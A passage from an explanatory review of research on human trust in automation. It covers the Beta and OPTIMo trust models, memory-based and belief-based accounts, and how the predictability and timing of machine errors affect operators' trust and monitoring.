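Guo and Yang's formula is known as the Beta model because alpha and beta define a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. The formula for trust is the mean of this distribution. Totals of 7 and 3 give a wide distribution with a standard deviation of 0.14, while totals of 70 and 30, which reflect ten times the experience, give a standard deviation of 0.05. A machine using the model could therefore estimate both a person's trust and the uncertainty of that estimate. *Improving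 Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) argues that robots need to account for this uncertainty when they adapt to people, and favors Beta distributions for that reason.

### Where trust settles

With the fixed steps of the previous section, trust would keep rising or falling until it reached the end of the scale. In the Beta model, trust settles at a level in between. If a system has reliability r, then after n trials it has had about r × n successes and (1 − r) × n failures. As n grows, the starting totals matter less and less, and trust approaches:

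r × w_s ÷ (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With w_s = 1 and w_f = 3, trust in a 90% reliable system settles at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), which is 0.75. For a 70% reliable system it settles at 0.44, and for a 99% reliable one at 0.97. If the two weights are equal, trust settles at the system's reliability, r. In this model, an operator who always gives failures more weight will undertrust every imperfect system, however long they use it.

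This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the system's ability is constant, that it either succeeds or fails at each task, and that the result is known immediately. The model also assumes that w_s and w_f never change and that operators forget nothing. An operator who gradually stopped giving failures extra weight would not end up with lasting undertrust.

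Using the word "undertrust" also assumes that a trust rating is a probability, which it may not be. In the data Guo and Yang used, participants rated the system's reliability and their trust in it separately. The limit of 0.75 is therefore better read as a prediction of where ratings will settle.

An experiment by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues shows how much the assumption of constant ability matters. Their aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability over 300 trials. With the starting totals and weights above, and reliability rising evenly, the Beta model predicts that trust would drop from 0.70 to about 0.32 in the first fifty trials, then climb to 0.50 by the end. Participants' trust declined instead. Guo and Yang say that researchers still need to test whether their method works with systems that improve over time, and this result suggests that it might not.

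### How accurate is the Beta model?

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance task. Participants steered four drones with a joystick and also looked for threats in the drones' photographs, with help from an automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

For each participant in turn, the researchers used the other 38 to learn which starting totals and weights were common. They adjusted these four numbers to fit the participant's first ten ratings, then updated them with one more rating every ten trials. The model predicted the ratings in between. The researchers measured its accuracy by the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that counts large errors more heavily.

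The prediction error was 0.072 for the Beta model, 0.101 for a model based on Lee and Moray's equation, and 0.139 for OPTIMo. The three models normally use different information, so Guo and Yang altered the last two to use only the system's record of successes and failures. This makes the comparison a poor test of OPTIMo, which normally also infers trust from how people behave and relies heavily on whether the operator intervenes.

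The Beta model's accuracy also depended on how often people reported their trust. Its error was 0.059 when they gave a rating every two trials and 0.085 when they gave one every 25 trials. Increasing the number of ratings at the start from 5 to 40 helped less, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068.

Guo and Yang do not report how accurately one could predict trust by assuming that it stays at its last reported value. This comparison would be useful because most participants' trust settled during the task, so a formula that predicted no change might do quite well.

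### Inferring trust from what operators do

When operators take over from a machine, they reveal something about their trust without having to rate it. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes how the OPTIMo model uses this evidence. Anqi Xu developed the model with Gregory Dudek so that a robot could detect a loss of trust and respond to it.

Xu collected data from 21 robotics researchers who supervised a simulated drone as it followed features such as a highway, a forest path and a coastline. They could take over the steering at any time. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the system prompted them to indicate with a button press whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. After each session of about a minute, they rated their trust on a scale.

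OPTIMo divides time into short windows, such as three seconds, and keeps a probability for each of 300 levels of trust between 0 and 1. It first shifts these probabilities towards higher or lower trust, depending on how well the robot is performing and whether its performance has just changed, and spreads them out a little because people's reactions vary. Then it uses Bayes' rule to increase the probability of trust levels that fit what the operator has just done. Taking over the steering is evidence of low or falling trust, unless the operator had to steer the drone towards a new target. Button presses and ratings also count as evidence when available.

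Xu fits the model separately to each person and gives the numbers for one of them. In the first step, a window of good performance raised this person's trust by 0.0064. The first window of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further window lowered it by 0.0089. According to the fitted model, this person was also quick to take over, with a 99.6% chance of intervening if their trust was steady at 0.80 but only a 0.4% chance at 0.87. An intervention was therefore strong evidence about this person's trust, but it would be much weaker evidence for someone who often takes over out of habit.

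After training on this person's first five sessions, OPTIMo predicted whether they would intervene in the last five with 72% accuracy and which button they would press with 70% accuracy. Its error in predicting their trust ratings was 0.09, but there were only five ratings to predict. Xu reports that OPTIMo was more accurate than several earlier models across the whole study, while Guo and Yang found the Beta model more accurate than a reduced version of OPTIMo. Independent researchers would have to compare the complete models on new data to settle which is more accurate.

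Fitting a model to each person takes time, but Xu had already found that a single formula for everyone did not work very well. Xu built a regression model from 120 reported changes in trust, and its typical error for new people was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. At that error, 95% of its predictions would be within about 0.37 of the true change, which is not precise enough to tell a moderate loss of trust from a small gain.

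Participants in Xu's study flew every route twice. They intervened about as often the second time, but their trust ratings were noticeably different. A model that inferred trust from interventions alone would have missed this change.

Other researchers have used physical signals to estimate trust. Guo and Yang describe work by Hu and colleagues, who classified people as trusting or distrusting from their brain activity and the electrical conductance of their skin, and by Lu and Sarter, who used eye movements. Guo and Yang object that such sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Theory of Trust*, point out that researchers may still need people's own ratings to check estimates based on behaviour or physical signals.

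This is a particular problem in cars, where drivers can hardly rate their trust every few seconds. *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety* (Wen and Mounir, 2025) proposes building trust models into vehicles, with thresholds at which the car would alert the driver or explain more of what it is doing. Such a model would probably have to estimate trust mostly from drivers' takeovers and glances at the road. The driving studies that Ebinger and colleagues reviewed disagree about whether people who trust a car more watch the road less, so one threshold would probably not suit every driver.

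### Models of memory and understanding

In the Beta model, a failure from an hour ago counts as much as one from the last trial. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) instead use ACT-R, a computer simulation of human memory and decision-making, and assume that trust needs no mechanism of its own. The simulated operator stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. To decide whether to rely on the automation again, it combines the outcomes of similar past experiences, giving more weight to stronger memories.

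Memories become stronger with repetition and weaker with time. In the formula for a memory's strength, an experience from t units of time ago contributes t to the power −d, where d sets the speed of forgetting. If d is 0.5, an experience from 100 units ago contributes a tenth as much as one from 1 unit ago.

Lebiere and colleagues compared the simulation with people searching for a target in aerial images. Before each search, participants chose between two sources of help. An automated assistant immediately showed an arrow, which was right 70% of the time, while a human commander's arrow was always right but took five seconds to appear. The simulation's choices matched the participants' well, and its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability was similar to their ratings.

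Because old outcomes fade in a memory model, its predicted trust should respond to a change in reliability faster than the Beta model's. A memory model might also explain why trust did not recover in Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment, if people who had stopped paying attention to the aid stored few new memories to replace the old failures. But no one seems to have tested this explanation on those data.

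All of these models assume that trust builds up from outcomes. Zahedi and colleagues instead base it on what people believe about how a machine works. They define trust as the probability a person assigns to the machine meeting some standard, such as making a cup of coffee with an acceptable amount of effort. In their example, an office robot needs coffee powder from a high shelf. Its supervisor considers four possibilities: the robot can reach the shelf, it can't, it has a device for reaching high places, or it will get powder from another room.

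Suppose the supervisor thinks these four possibilities are equally likely, and that the robot's chances of meeting the standard under them are 90%, 0%, 50% and 20%. The supervisor's trust is the average, 40%. If the supervisor then sees the robot reach the shelf, trust jumps to 90% after a single observation. An explanation of how the robot works could have the same effect before the robot has done anything. The Beta model can't represent this, because only successes and failures change its totals. Zahedi and colleagues report that their measure of trust is comparable with Muir's questionnaire, but using it requires knowing which possibilities a person has in mind, which is much harder to observe than successes and failures.

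### Do people follow different patterns?

Guo and Yang's model predicted some people's trust much better than others'. The researchers used k-means clustering, which groups people with similar scores, to sort participants into three types based on the model's error for each person and the average logarithm of that person's trust ratings. People they call Bayesian decision makers changed their trust roughly as the model predicted. Oscillators' trust swung up and down much more, and disbelievers' trust stayed very low whatever the system did.

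In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) looked for the same types among 130 people doing a similar drone task. The automatic threat detector was only 62% to 70% reliable. They classified 91 people as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators, and the proportions did not differ significantly between reliability levels.

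These types depend partly on the method. Since one of the two measures is the Beta model's error, an oscillator is by definition someone whose trust the model predicts badly. Researchers who used other measures found other groups. According to Chung and Yang, McMahon and colleagues divided people into followers and preservers by how they responded to a robot's recommendations. Liu and colleagues studied drivers in takeover situations and found a confident group and a sceptical one. The confident drivers started with higher trust, lost it more slowly after a violation, and regained more of it. The evidence seems to show that people differ widely, but not that they fall into exactly three types.

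The table gives the average starting trust and weights that Chung and Yang's fitted models imply for each type. The last column gives the result of the long-run formula for a system that is 70% reliable.

| Type | People | Starting trust | w_s | w_f | Long-run trust at 70% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision maker | 91 | 0.64 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| Disbeliever | 25 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 0.13 |
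| Oscillator | 14 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

For the largest group, failures had slightly less weight than successes, so the model does not predict lasting undertrust for them. Across the whole sample, the average w_f was larger than the average w_s, mainly because of the disbelievers. In Guo and Yang's earlier data, w_f was generally larger than w_s. The difference may come from the automation's lower reliability in the later study, which gave people reason to expect failures from the start.

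The fitted starting totals for the largest group are also surprisingly large, about 232 for alpha and 128 for beta. With totals this large, a first failure lowers trust by only about 0.3 points out of 100, whereas Yang and colleagues measured drops of around 4 points in their memory task. A few people with very large totals may have raised the averages, and the tasks differed. It is also possible that the model predicts this group well because their trust hardly changed overall, and that it smooths over the ups and downs from trial to trial.

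Disbelievers also followed the detector without checking it on only 18% of trials, compared with 42% for Bayesian decision makers. The extra checking did not make them significantly better at detecting threats, and it took time away from their other task, keeping a drifting circle on a crosshair with a joystick. As a result, their total score was about 11% lower, even though the detector they distrusted was wrong on at least 30% of trials.

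Before the experiment, Chung and Yang had measured 28 personal characteristics, and seven of them differed significantly between the types. Disbelievers expected automation to help them less and to be further from perfect, and they tended to score higher on neuroticism. Oscillators scored higher on positive mood and on a cultural scale called masculinity, which measures belief in separate roles for men and women. They were also more extraverted than disbelievers and scored higher on intellect, a trait that includes imagination and wide interests. With 28 comparisons, one or two would probably reach significance by chance, and the results for extraversion and neuroticism were borderline.

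Chung and Yang then used the seven characteristics to build a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions about their scores. It identified the right type for 70.0% of people in a test group, about as accurate as guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker, since 91 of the 130 participants (70.0%) were. The tree did identify some disbelievers and oscillators, which that guess would miss. But Chung and Yang had chosen the seven characteristics using all 130 people, including those in the test group, so the tree would probably do worse with new people. Because disbelievers' trust is almost always low, a few early trust ratings might well identify them better than a personality questionnaire.

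## Does it matter whether errors are predictable?

Predictable errors do less harm than random ones, because an operator who knows where a system fails can take over there and leave the rest to the automation. Operators may also trust such a system more, but this is less certain. The best-known experiment suggested that they do, but a later repeat, with usable data from only nine participants, found a different pattern.

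### Two cars that are both 90% reliable

Suppose two automated cars each drive 100 stretches of road, 10 of them in fog. Each car fails on 10 stretches, so each is 90% reliable. The first car fails on every foggy stretch and nowhere else, while the second fails at random. When their drivers steer by hand, they succeed on 9 out of 10 stretches in any weather.

The driver of the first car can take the wheel whenever there is fog. The car then completes the 90 clear stretches and the driver completes 9 of the foggy ones, for a total of 99. The driver of the second car gains nothing by choosing in advance which stretches to drive by hand, because driver and car are equally good everywhere. This driver can improve on 90 only by watching for the car's mistakes and correcting them as they happen. Correcting half of them would raise the total to 95, but the driver would have to watch all 100 stretches.

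The right level of trust also differs between the cars. A driver should expect the second car to succeed 90% of the time in any weather. The same expectation of the first car would have poor resolution, because it would be 10 points too low in clear weather and 90 points too high in fog. The Beta model would predict the same trust in both cars, since their counts are the same.

The first car also has a disadvantage, because its reliability depends on the weather. In a month when 30 of the 100 stretches are foggy, its reliability falls to 70%, while the second car's stays at 90%. But a driver who knows about the fog can plan to do more of the driving.

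Lewis and colleagues report that faults known in advance do not necessarily lower people's trust, perhaps because the operator faces less uncertainty and therefore less risk. They suggest that predictability may matter as much as reliability, or more. However, Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) cites two driving studies in which people who had heard about a system's limitations started with lower trust than people who had not. Lower trust in the car that fails in fog would be an improvement if it applied only in fog.

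### Predictability, dependability and faith

Muir proposed in 1994 that trust in a machine rests on predictability, dependability and faith. She took all three from research by Rempel and colleagues on trust in lasting relationships between people.

In Muir's account, predictability is how consistently the machine acts in a given situation. Dependability is how far the operator can count on the machine as a whole, rather than on any particular action. Faith is the expectation that it will cope with future situations for which its past behaviour is little guide. A driver who has seen a car take the same bend correctly twenty times has reason to find it predictable there. If the driver concludes that the car can be counted on in general, the driver judges it dependable. Letting it drive on snow for the first time takes faith.

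Muir expected trust to grow in this order, with faith coming last. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested this in their pump study by having operators rate each of the three bases and their overall trust, then checking which base best predicted overall trust at different points. They found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor at first and predictability the best predictor at the end. Lee and See attributed this to the description that operators had read beforehand.

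When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. The table shows how much of the variation in that trust each base accounted for on its own.

| When operators gave the ratings | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| After the first training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
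| After the last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| After the last run of the error-free plant | 69% | 90% | 52% |

These percentages come from nine people, because Lee excluded three of the original twelve for letting their plants crash. After the first training session, the predictors predictability and dependability were also so closely related that the analysis could hardly separate them.

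The wording of the questions may partly explain why dependability followed overall trust more closely than predictability did. The dependability question, "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?", is close to a question about trust itself. The predictability question was whether the operator could foresee the pump's behaviour from moment to moment, and an operator could answer yes about a pump that always does the wrong thing. The result therefore does not show that predictability is unimportant.

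In the replication reported in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), operators left the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the original study. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who grew up with automation may start by assuming it works. Jieun Lee also considers the possibility that participants found manual control hard and used the automatic pump because they lacked confidence in themselves.

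*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* reports two more experiments with the plant by Long, Lee and colleagues. Dependability was again the best predictor at first, while predictability and faith became important later. Like the first replication, these experiments found that trust did not start with faith, although the same researchers took part in both projects. The results may differ outside the laboratory. Jieun Lee describes a study by Balfe and colleagues in which predictability was important to the trust of professional rail operators, who cannot ignore small errors as a student in a simulation can.

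### Constant and variable pump errors

Researchers also used the pasteurisation plant to test predictability more directly, by giving the pump different kinds of error. In Jieun Lee's version, one pump delivered exactly the flow the operator requested, another always delivered 10% more, and a third varied at random around the requested flow, with a standard deviation of 2%. The display could be accurate, 10% too high, or randomly wrong, and each operator worked with all nine combinations of pump and display.

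An operator can correct for a constant error. If a pump always delivers 10% more than requested, an operator who wants 80 litres per second can request about 73. No request will reliably produce 80 if the pump's error varies at random.

Lewis and colleagues summarize Muir and Moray's study as showing that varying faults lowered operators' trust more than large constant ones. Trust tended to grow with use if the pump was accurate or constantly wrong, but not if its error varied. Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence in the pump lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance, so operators were not judging the pump only by how much milk they produced.

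The replication did not find this pattern. On a 0-to-100 scale, trust averaged about 80 for both the accurate pump and the randomly varying one, and about 76 for the pump with a constant error, but these differences were not statistically significant. Over four runs, trust in the varying pump rose from 77 to 80, much as it did for the accurate pump. Trust in the constant-error pump did not rise significantly.

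The sizes of the errors probably matter here, because the experiment compared a small unpredictable error with a large predictable one. The varying error had a standard deviation of 2%, so that pump was typically wrong by less than 2%, while the constant error was 10%. Operators also got better results with the varying pump, pasteurising 95% of the milk, compared with 91% when the error was constant. A fairer test of predictability would give both pumps errors of the same typical size.

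Operators may not have noticed how the pump varied. Nine of the twelve told Lee they knew there were errors, but they could not say how pump errors differed from display errors. The default flow in the replication was 20 litres per second, while an illustration of the original plant showed 80. A 2% error is 0.4 litres per second at the lower flow and 1.6 at the higher one, so the error would have been easier to see in the original.

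Random errors in the display lowered trust from 83 with an accurate display to 75. This somewhat supports the idea that unpredictability matters when operators can see it, but the evidence is not strong, with nine people and a p-value of 0.04.

Lee also tested drivers in a simulator where the system failed because of either a design limitation, which drivers could in principle learn about beforehand, or a malfunction, which they could not foresee. Lee expected trust to recover after the limitation but not after the malfunction. However, drivers seemed to react mainly to the fact that a dangerous failure had happened, and much less to its type. A driver who doesn't expect a limitation may experience it just like a malfunction.

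### Errors on easy tasks

People often have to guess where a system will fail before they have seen many failures. They may naturally guess that it will fail on the tasks they find hard themselves, and an error on an easy task contradicts this guess.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested how an automated aid's errors on easy and difficult trials affected people searching for targets. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it made errors either only on difficult trials or on both kinds. In both experiments, people who saw errors on easy trials trusted the aid less, and they disagreed with it more on difficult trials too.

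This reaction makes sense if tasks have a fixed order of difficulty, so that anyone who fails at an easy one must also fail at a hard one. That is a fair assumption about most people, but different tasks may be hard for a machine. In that case, the reaction can be harmful.

Suppose an operator working alone correctly classifies all 50 easy pictures in a set but only 30 of the 50 hard ones. One aid makes 10 errors, all on hard pictures. The operator does best by classifying the easy pictures alone and following the aid on the hard ones, which gets 90 right. Another aid also makes 10 errors, but all on easy pictures, so the same plan gets all 100 right. The second aid is more useful to an operator who knows its pattern, because it fails only where the operator doesn't need it. But errors on easy pictures look more foolish, and an operator who responds by ignoring the aid on hard pictures would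 get only 80 right.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Operators also draw conclusions from how a machine fails. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in betting on the coin) to 5 (very confident in betting on the robot).

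The three categories of robot failure come from research on human error. In a slip, the robot has the right plan but the physical action fails. In a lapse, it loses the plan partway through. In a mistake, it carries out the wrong plan. The table shows how participants' scores changed after a single failure.

| What the robot did | Category | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of picking it up | Slip | −3.40 |
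| Reached for the bottle and froze | Lapse | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | Mistake | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | Mistake | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | Mistake | +0.19 |

The evidence for a difference between these failures is weak. The difference was statistically significant before the researchers corrected for running several tests (p = 0.034) but not afterwards (p = 0.068). Putting the flask in the bin is also a doubtful example of a failure, because 42% of the people who saw it thought the robot had done its job. Earlier experiments gave mixed results, and in one, slips and mistakes harmed trust equally.

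If the pattern is real, participants may have credited the robot for the part of the task it did successfully. One person who had seen the stapler go into the bin believed in the robot's abilities but was not sure it would pick up the right item next time. This is a form of functional specificity, since the person trusted the robot's grip more than its choice of object.

But the next bet was on the same task, and a robot that throws away a stapler has failed at it as fully as one that can't grip the bottle. So participants may have been too lenient towards mistakes. A smoothly executed mistake could also be more dangerous in a workplace than a failed grip, because a supervisor who glances over will see a robot that seems to be working normally.

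### Noise and miscalculation

How excusable an error seems can also depend on its cause. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, asked people to decide whether to close a school for snow, with the rule that it should close if at least 6 inches fell. They were given an automated forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable, and some also saw the raw data behind it.

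In the first experiment, with 208 participants, forecasts were wrong because the weather is hard to predict. The raw data agreed with the forecasts, so participants couldn't use the data to spot errors. In the second, with 163 participants, forecasts were wrong because the algorithm miscalculated, and participants could spot errors by comparing the forecasts with the raw data. Short expected that people might forgive errors caused by noisy weather more easily than miscalculations. Yet miscalculations are easier to work with, at least for someone who reads the data and can tell which forecasts to ignore.

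Across the two experiments, participants reported high trust in the forecasts, and more trust when the forecasts were more reliable. They also relied more on the more reliable forecasts, though still less than they should have. The raw data tended to help most when reliability was low, which makes sense because there were more errors to find. Short varied the cause of the errors between experiments, so any difference in trust might also come from differences between the two groups of participants.

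Even when errors are random, an operator can partly predict when they might lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a school uses snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close. If the forecast is 4 inches and 6 fall, the school stays open when it should close. If the forecast is 3 inches and 5 fall, the error is the same size, but staying open is the right choice. If forecasts are rarely wrong by more than 2 inches, someone who sees a forecast of 5 or 7 should be cautious, but can safely follow one of 1 or 12.

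### Learning the error boundary

Bansal and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "error boundary" for what an operator has to learn about an AI system that gives advice, namely which cases it gets right and which it gets wrong. They found that people learned the boundary more easily when it was simple, meaning that few features were needed to describe it, and when it was consistent, meaning that the system always failed in the same kind of case.

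The car that fails in every fog has about the simplest and most consistent boundary possible. Suppose instead that it fails only when fog, a bend and darkness occur together. These three features make eight combinations, and the car fails in one of them. A driver who has seen it fail once knows that all three features were present, but not which of them mattered. If they decide that fog was the cause, they will take over in all four combinations with fog, although they need to in only one. A driver who blames the bend will also take over whenever the car would fail, but will do a lot of unnecessary driving on clear days.

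The car may also fail inconsistently in fog. Suppose 20 of the 100 stretches are foggy and the car fails on a random half of those and on no others. Its reliability is still 90%. A driver who takes over in all fog will complete 18 of the 20 foggy stretches, for a total of 98, slightly worse than the 99 in the original example. The greater problem is learning to take over in fog. About a quarter of the time, the car will make no mistake on the first two foggy stretches, and the driver may reasonably conclude that it can handle fog.

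Users will probably find it much harder to learn where a language model fails. A car's driver can at least see the weather, but someone who asks a language model for advice may not know which features of a question make an error likely. The model can take almost any question, so a user will have seen it answer only a tiny share of the possible ones, and often won't find out whether an answer was right. Users may instead rely on how difficult a question seems to them. As in the target-detection experiments, one error on an easy question could then lead them to reject good advice on a hard one. A software update may also change where the model fails after the user has learned it.

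### Steady performance and complacency

Consistency can also lead people to stop watching a system that has worked well for a long time. In Muir and Moray's plant, the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Parasuraman and Riley list reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave participants several tasks to do at once and compared automation whose reliability was constant with automation whose reliability varied over time. Participants with the constant automation were worse at detecting its failures, an effect researchers call complacency. According to Lee and See, later experiments found similar results with experienced pilots and with rarer failures. But in an earlier study, people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost every failure, so competing tasks seem to be part of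 the cause.

This is consistent with the idea that predictable automation is safer, because automation can fail at a constant rate without its failures being predictable. The car that fails at random has a constant failure rate, and its driver may get used to that rate without knowing when the next failure will come. The driver of the other car can use fog as a cue to pay attention. A varying failure rate may have kept participants alert, but they still would not have known which of the automation's actions to check.

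Knowing where a system fails can be dangerous when that knowledge goes out of date. A driver who knows that a car's automation fails in fog has good reason to watch a video in clear weather. If dirt on a camera then makes the car fail on a sunny day, this driver may react later than one who never learned to trust the car anywhere.

Missing a failure is not always a sign of complacency, however. Lee and See cite Moray's objection that operators may be weighing the time and effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. If each check takes 10 seconds and the automation fails once in 1,000 checks, the operator spends nearly three hours on checks for each failure caught. That is worthwhile if the failure could kill someone, but probably not if it would spoil a few litres of milk.

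## Does it matter when errors happen?

Timing clearly affects how much operators trust a system at the end of a session, because trust that has just fallen has had no time to recover. It is less clear whether timing changes how far trust falls. In a driving experiment that measured the fall directly, early and late failures lowered trust by about the same percentage. But two studies of algorithmic advice suggest that an early error reduces people's reliance on the advice more than a late one does.

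### Reasons to expect a difference

An early error may reduce trust more than a later one because it shapes the operator's first impression. A driver who has spent two minutes in an automated car has little else to judge it by. An early error may also lead the operator to stop using the system and so miss its later successes. Ebinger and colleagues expected early failures to reduce trust more because drivers understand automation better the longer they use it, and people lose less trust over a failure they can explain.

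A late error may damage trust more than an early one because the operator remembers it more clearly when rating their trust. Psychologists call the extra weight people give to recent events recency bias, and the extra weight they give to the first events primacy bias. A late error also contradicts what the operator has come to expect after a long run of successes, and if trust has risen during that run, it can drop further.

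*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) describes a related argument by Wickens and Xu that a system's first failure can lower trust more than later failures do. They thought this would depend largely on the instructions operators had received. But a first failure can happen early or late in use, so their argument does not establish whether early or late errors lower trust more.

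The trust formulas covered earlier also make different predictions. In the Beta model, an early failure causes a larger fall because the operator has little experience to weigh against it. With the same made-up values as before (alpha = 7, beta = 3, w_s = 1 and w_f = 3), a failure on the first trial lowers trust from 0.70 to 0.54, while a failure after 20 successes lowers it from 0.90 to 0.82. But an operator who has seen 20 successes and one failure ends up at 0.82 whenever the failure happened, because the model doesn't account for order.

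In Lee and Moray's formula, a fault lowers trust by the same amount whether it happens early or late, but the effect fades over the following trials, so only a recent fault makes much difference to the final trust rating.

### Trust at the end of a session

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people operate a robot whose autonomous mode became unreliable for a while, at different points in different runs. The unreliable period affected people's trust, when and how often they switched the robot's mode, and how well they thought they had performed. Their trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. According to Ebinger and colleagues, a questionnaire at the end showed lower trust when the unreliable period had come late, which the researchers attributed to recency bias.

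The next year, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, also asked people about their trust during the run. Early drops in reliability reduced trust, but this loss did not show up in a questionnaire at the end. When the researchers added up the ratings from the whole run, trust was lower after early drops than after late ones, the opposite of the 2012 result.

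Sanchez also found a recency effect. His participants drove a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-warning system while doing a second task by hand. The system made its errors in the first half of the session, in the second half, or throughout. The more recent the errors were, the less participants trusted the system and the less reliable they thought it had been.

For a closer comparison, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, showed 53 participants six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a small table, so that everyone saw the same successes and failures. The robot fetched everything it should have in two videos, only some of the parts in another two, and nothing in the last two. One group saw the failures first, another in the middle, and a third at the end. After a short memory game, participants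 rated the robot's competence and their trust in it on scales from 1 to 7.

| When the failures came | Competence | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.93 | 3.68 |
| In the middle | 2.88 | 3.65 |
| Last | 2.01 | 2.59 |

Trust in the robot was about one point lower when the session ended on failures, while starting with failures made no measurable difference. Participants had also rated the robot's competence after each video, and those ratings averaged about the same in all three groups. This doesn't show that trust stayed the same during the session, because each rating covered only the video participants had just watched.

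The effect of a late error may also depend on how serious it is. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine they were looking for military threats or protecting children from harmful images on social media. An AI system classified 14 images for them. In most groups it wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5.

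Average trust was only slightly higher after an error on the first image (3.11) than after an error on the last (3.01). But when the last image was wrong, trust averaged 2.72 if the error was severe and 3.35 if it was minor. The drop after severe late errors was clear only in the military task. Among people who had seen an error, the effect of timing was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the evidence that it depended on severity was weaker (p = 0.08).

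One participant, who had seen an error on the first image, wrote that the system had gone from bad to surprisingly good once it started getting the others right. However, Freel and colleagues mention an experiment by Rossi and colleagues in which a companion robot's severe errors harmed trust more at the beginning of the interaction than at the end.

### How the measure can create a timing effect

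When people rate their trust at the end, they have had less time to regain it after a late error than after an early one. Freel's participants saw 13 correct answers after an error on the first image, but none after an error on the last. This difference could produce a recency effect even if people reacted to early and late errors in the same way.

Suppose two drivers each rate their trust ten times on a 100-point scale. Both start at 70, drop 30 points after a failure, and regain 10 points at each later rating until they are back at 70. The only difference is when the failure happens.

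| Failure happens | Ten ratings | Final rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before rating 2 | 70, 40, 50, 60, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 64 |
| Just before rating 10 | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 40 | 40 | 67 |

The late failure did much more harm as measured by the final rating, but the early failure did slightly more as measured by the average, because the session was long enough to include all the low ratings that followed it. The late failure would have led to equally low ratings if the drive had continued. If the late failure had come just before rating 7, the late driver would have had the same final rating (70) and average (64) as the early driver.

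Summing or averaging trust over a session can make early errors look more damaging than late ones, even if the operator weighs every success and failure equally. Suppose one system fails on the first three of ten tasks and another fails on the last three. If an operator's trust is the percentage of successes so far, trust in both systems ends at 70. But average trust over the ten tasks is 37 for the system that failed early and 94 for the one that failed late.

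Ebinger and colleagues suspect that Desai and colleagues' summed score was misleading because the runs ended too soon after a late drop in reliability, but this may not be the whole explanation. In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco reports that early drops affected trust during the run differently from both middle and late drops. A middle drop should leave some time for trust to recover, although the run could still end before recovery is complete if trust recovers slowly enough.

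A more direct way to study timing is to compare the rating just before a failure with the one just after it. In the example above, both drivers' ratings fall by 30 points.

### Early and late swerves in a driving simulator

Ebinger and colleagues compared early and late failures in a driving experiment. Their 40 participants had little or no experience of automated driving and completed three drives on the same 33-kilometre stretch of motorway. The automation failed in the third drive, when the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened after about 4 and 9 kilometres for half of the drivers, and after about 22 and 27 kilometres for the other half. At the speed limit of 130 km/h, the early swerves would come about two and four minutes into the drive, and the late ones after about ten and twelve.

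On average, trust fell by 30.9% after an early failure and by 34.6% after a late one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.629). The researchers compared percentages because trust tends to rise during a drive, so drivers have more trust to lose later. For example, a driver whose rating falls from 6 to 4 loses 2 points and one whose rating falls from 4.5 to 3 loses 1.5, but both lose a third of their trust.

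With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Drivers' reactions varied widely, with standard deviations of 27 percentage points in the early group and 21 in the late group. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from early failures doing 12 points more damage to late failures doing 19 points more. A very large timing effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one in either direction is still possible.

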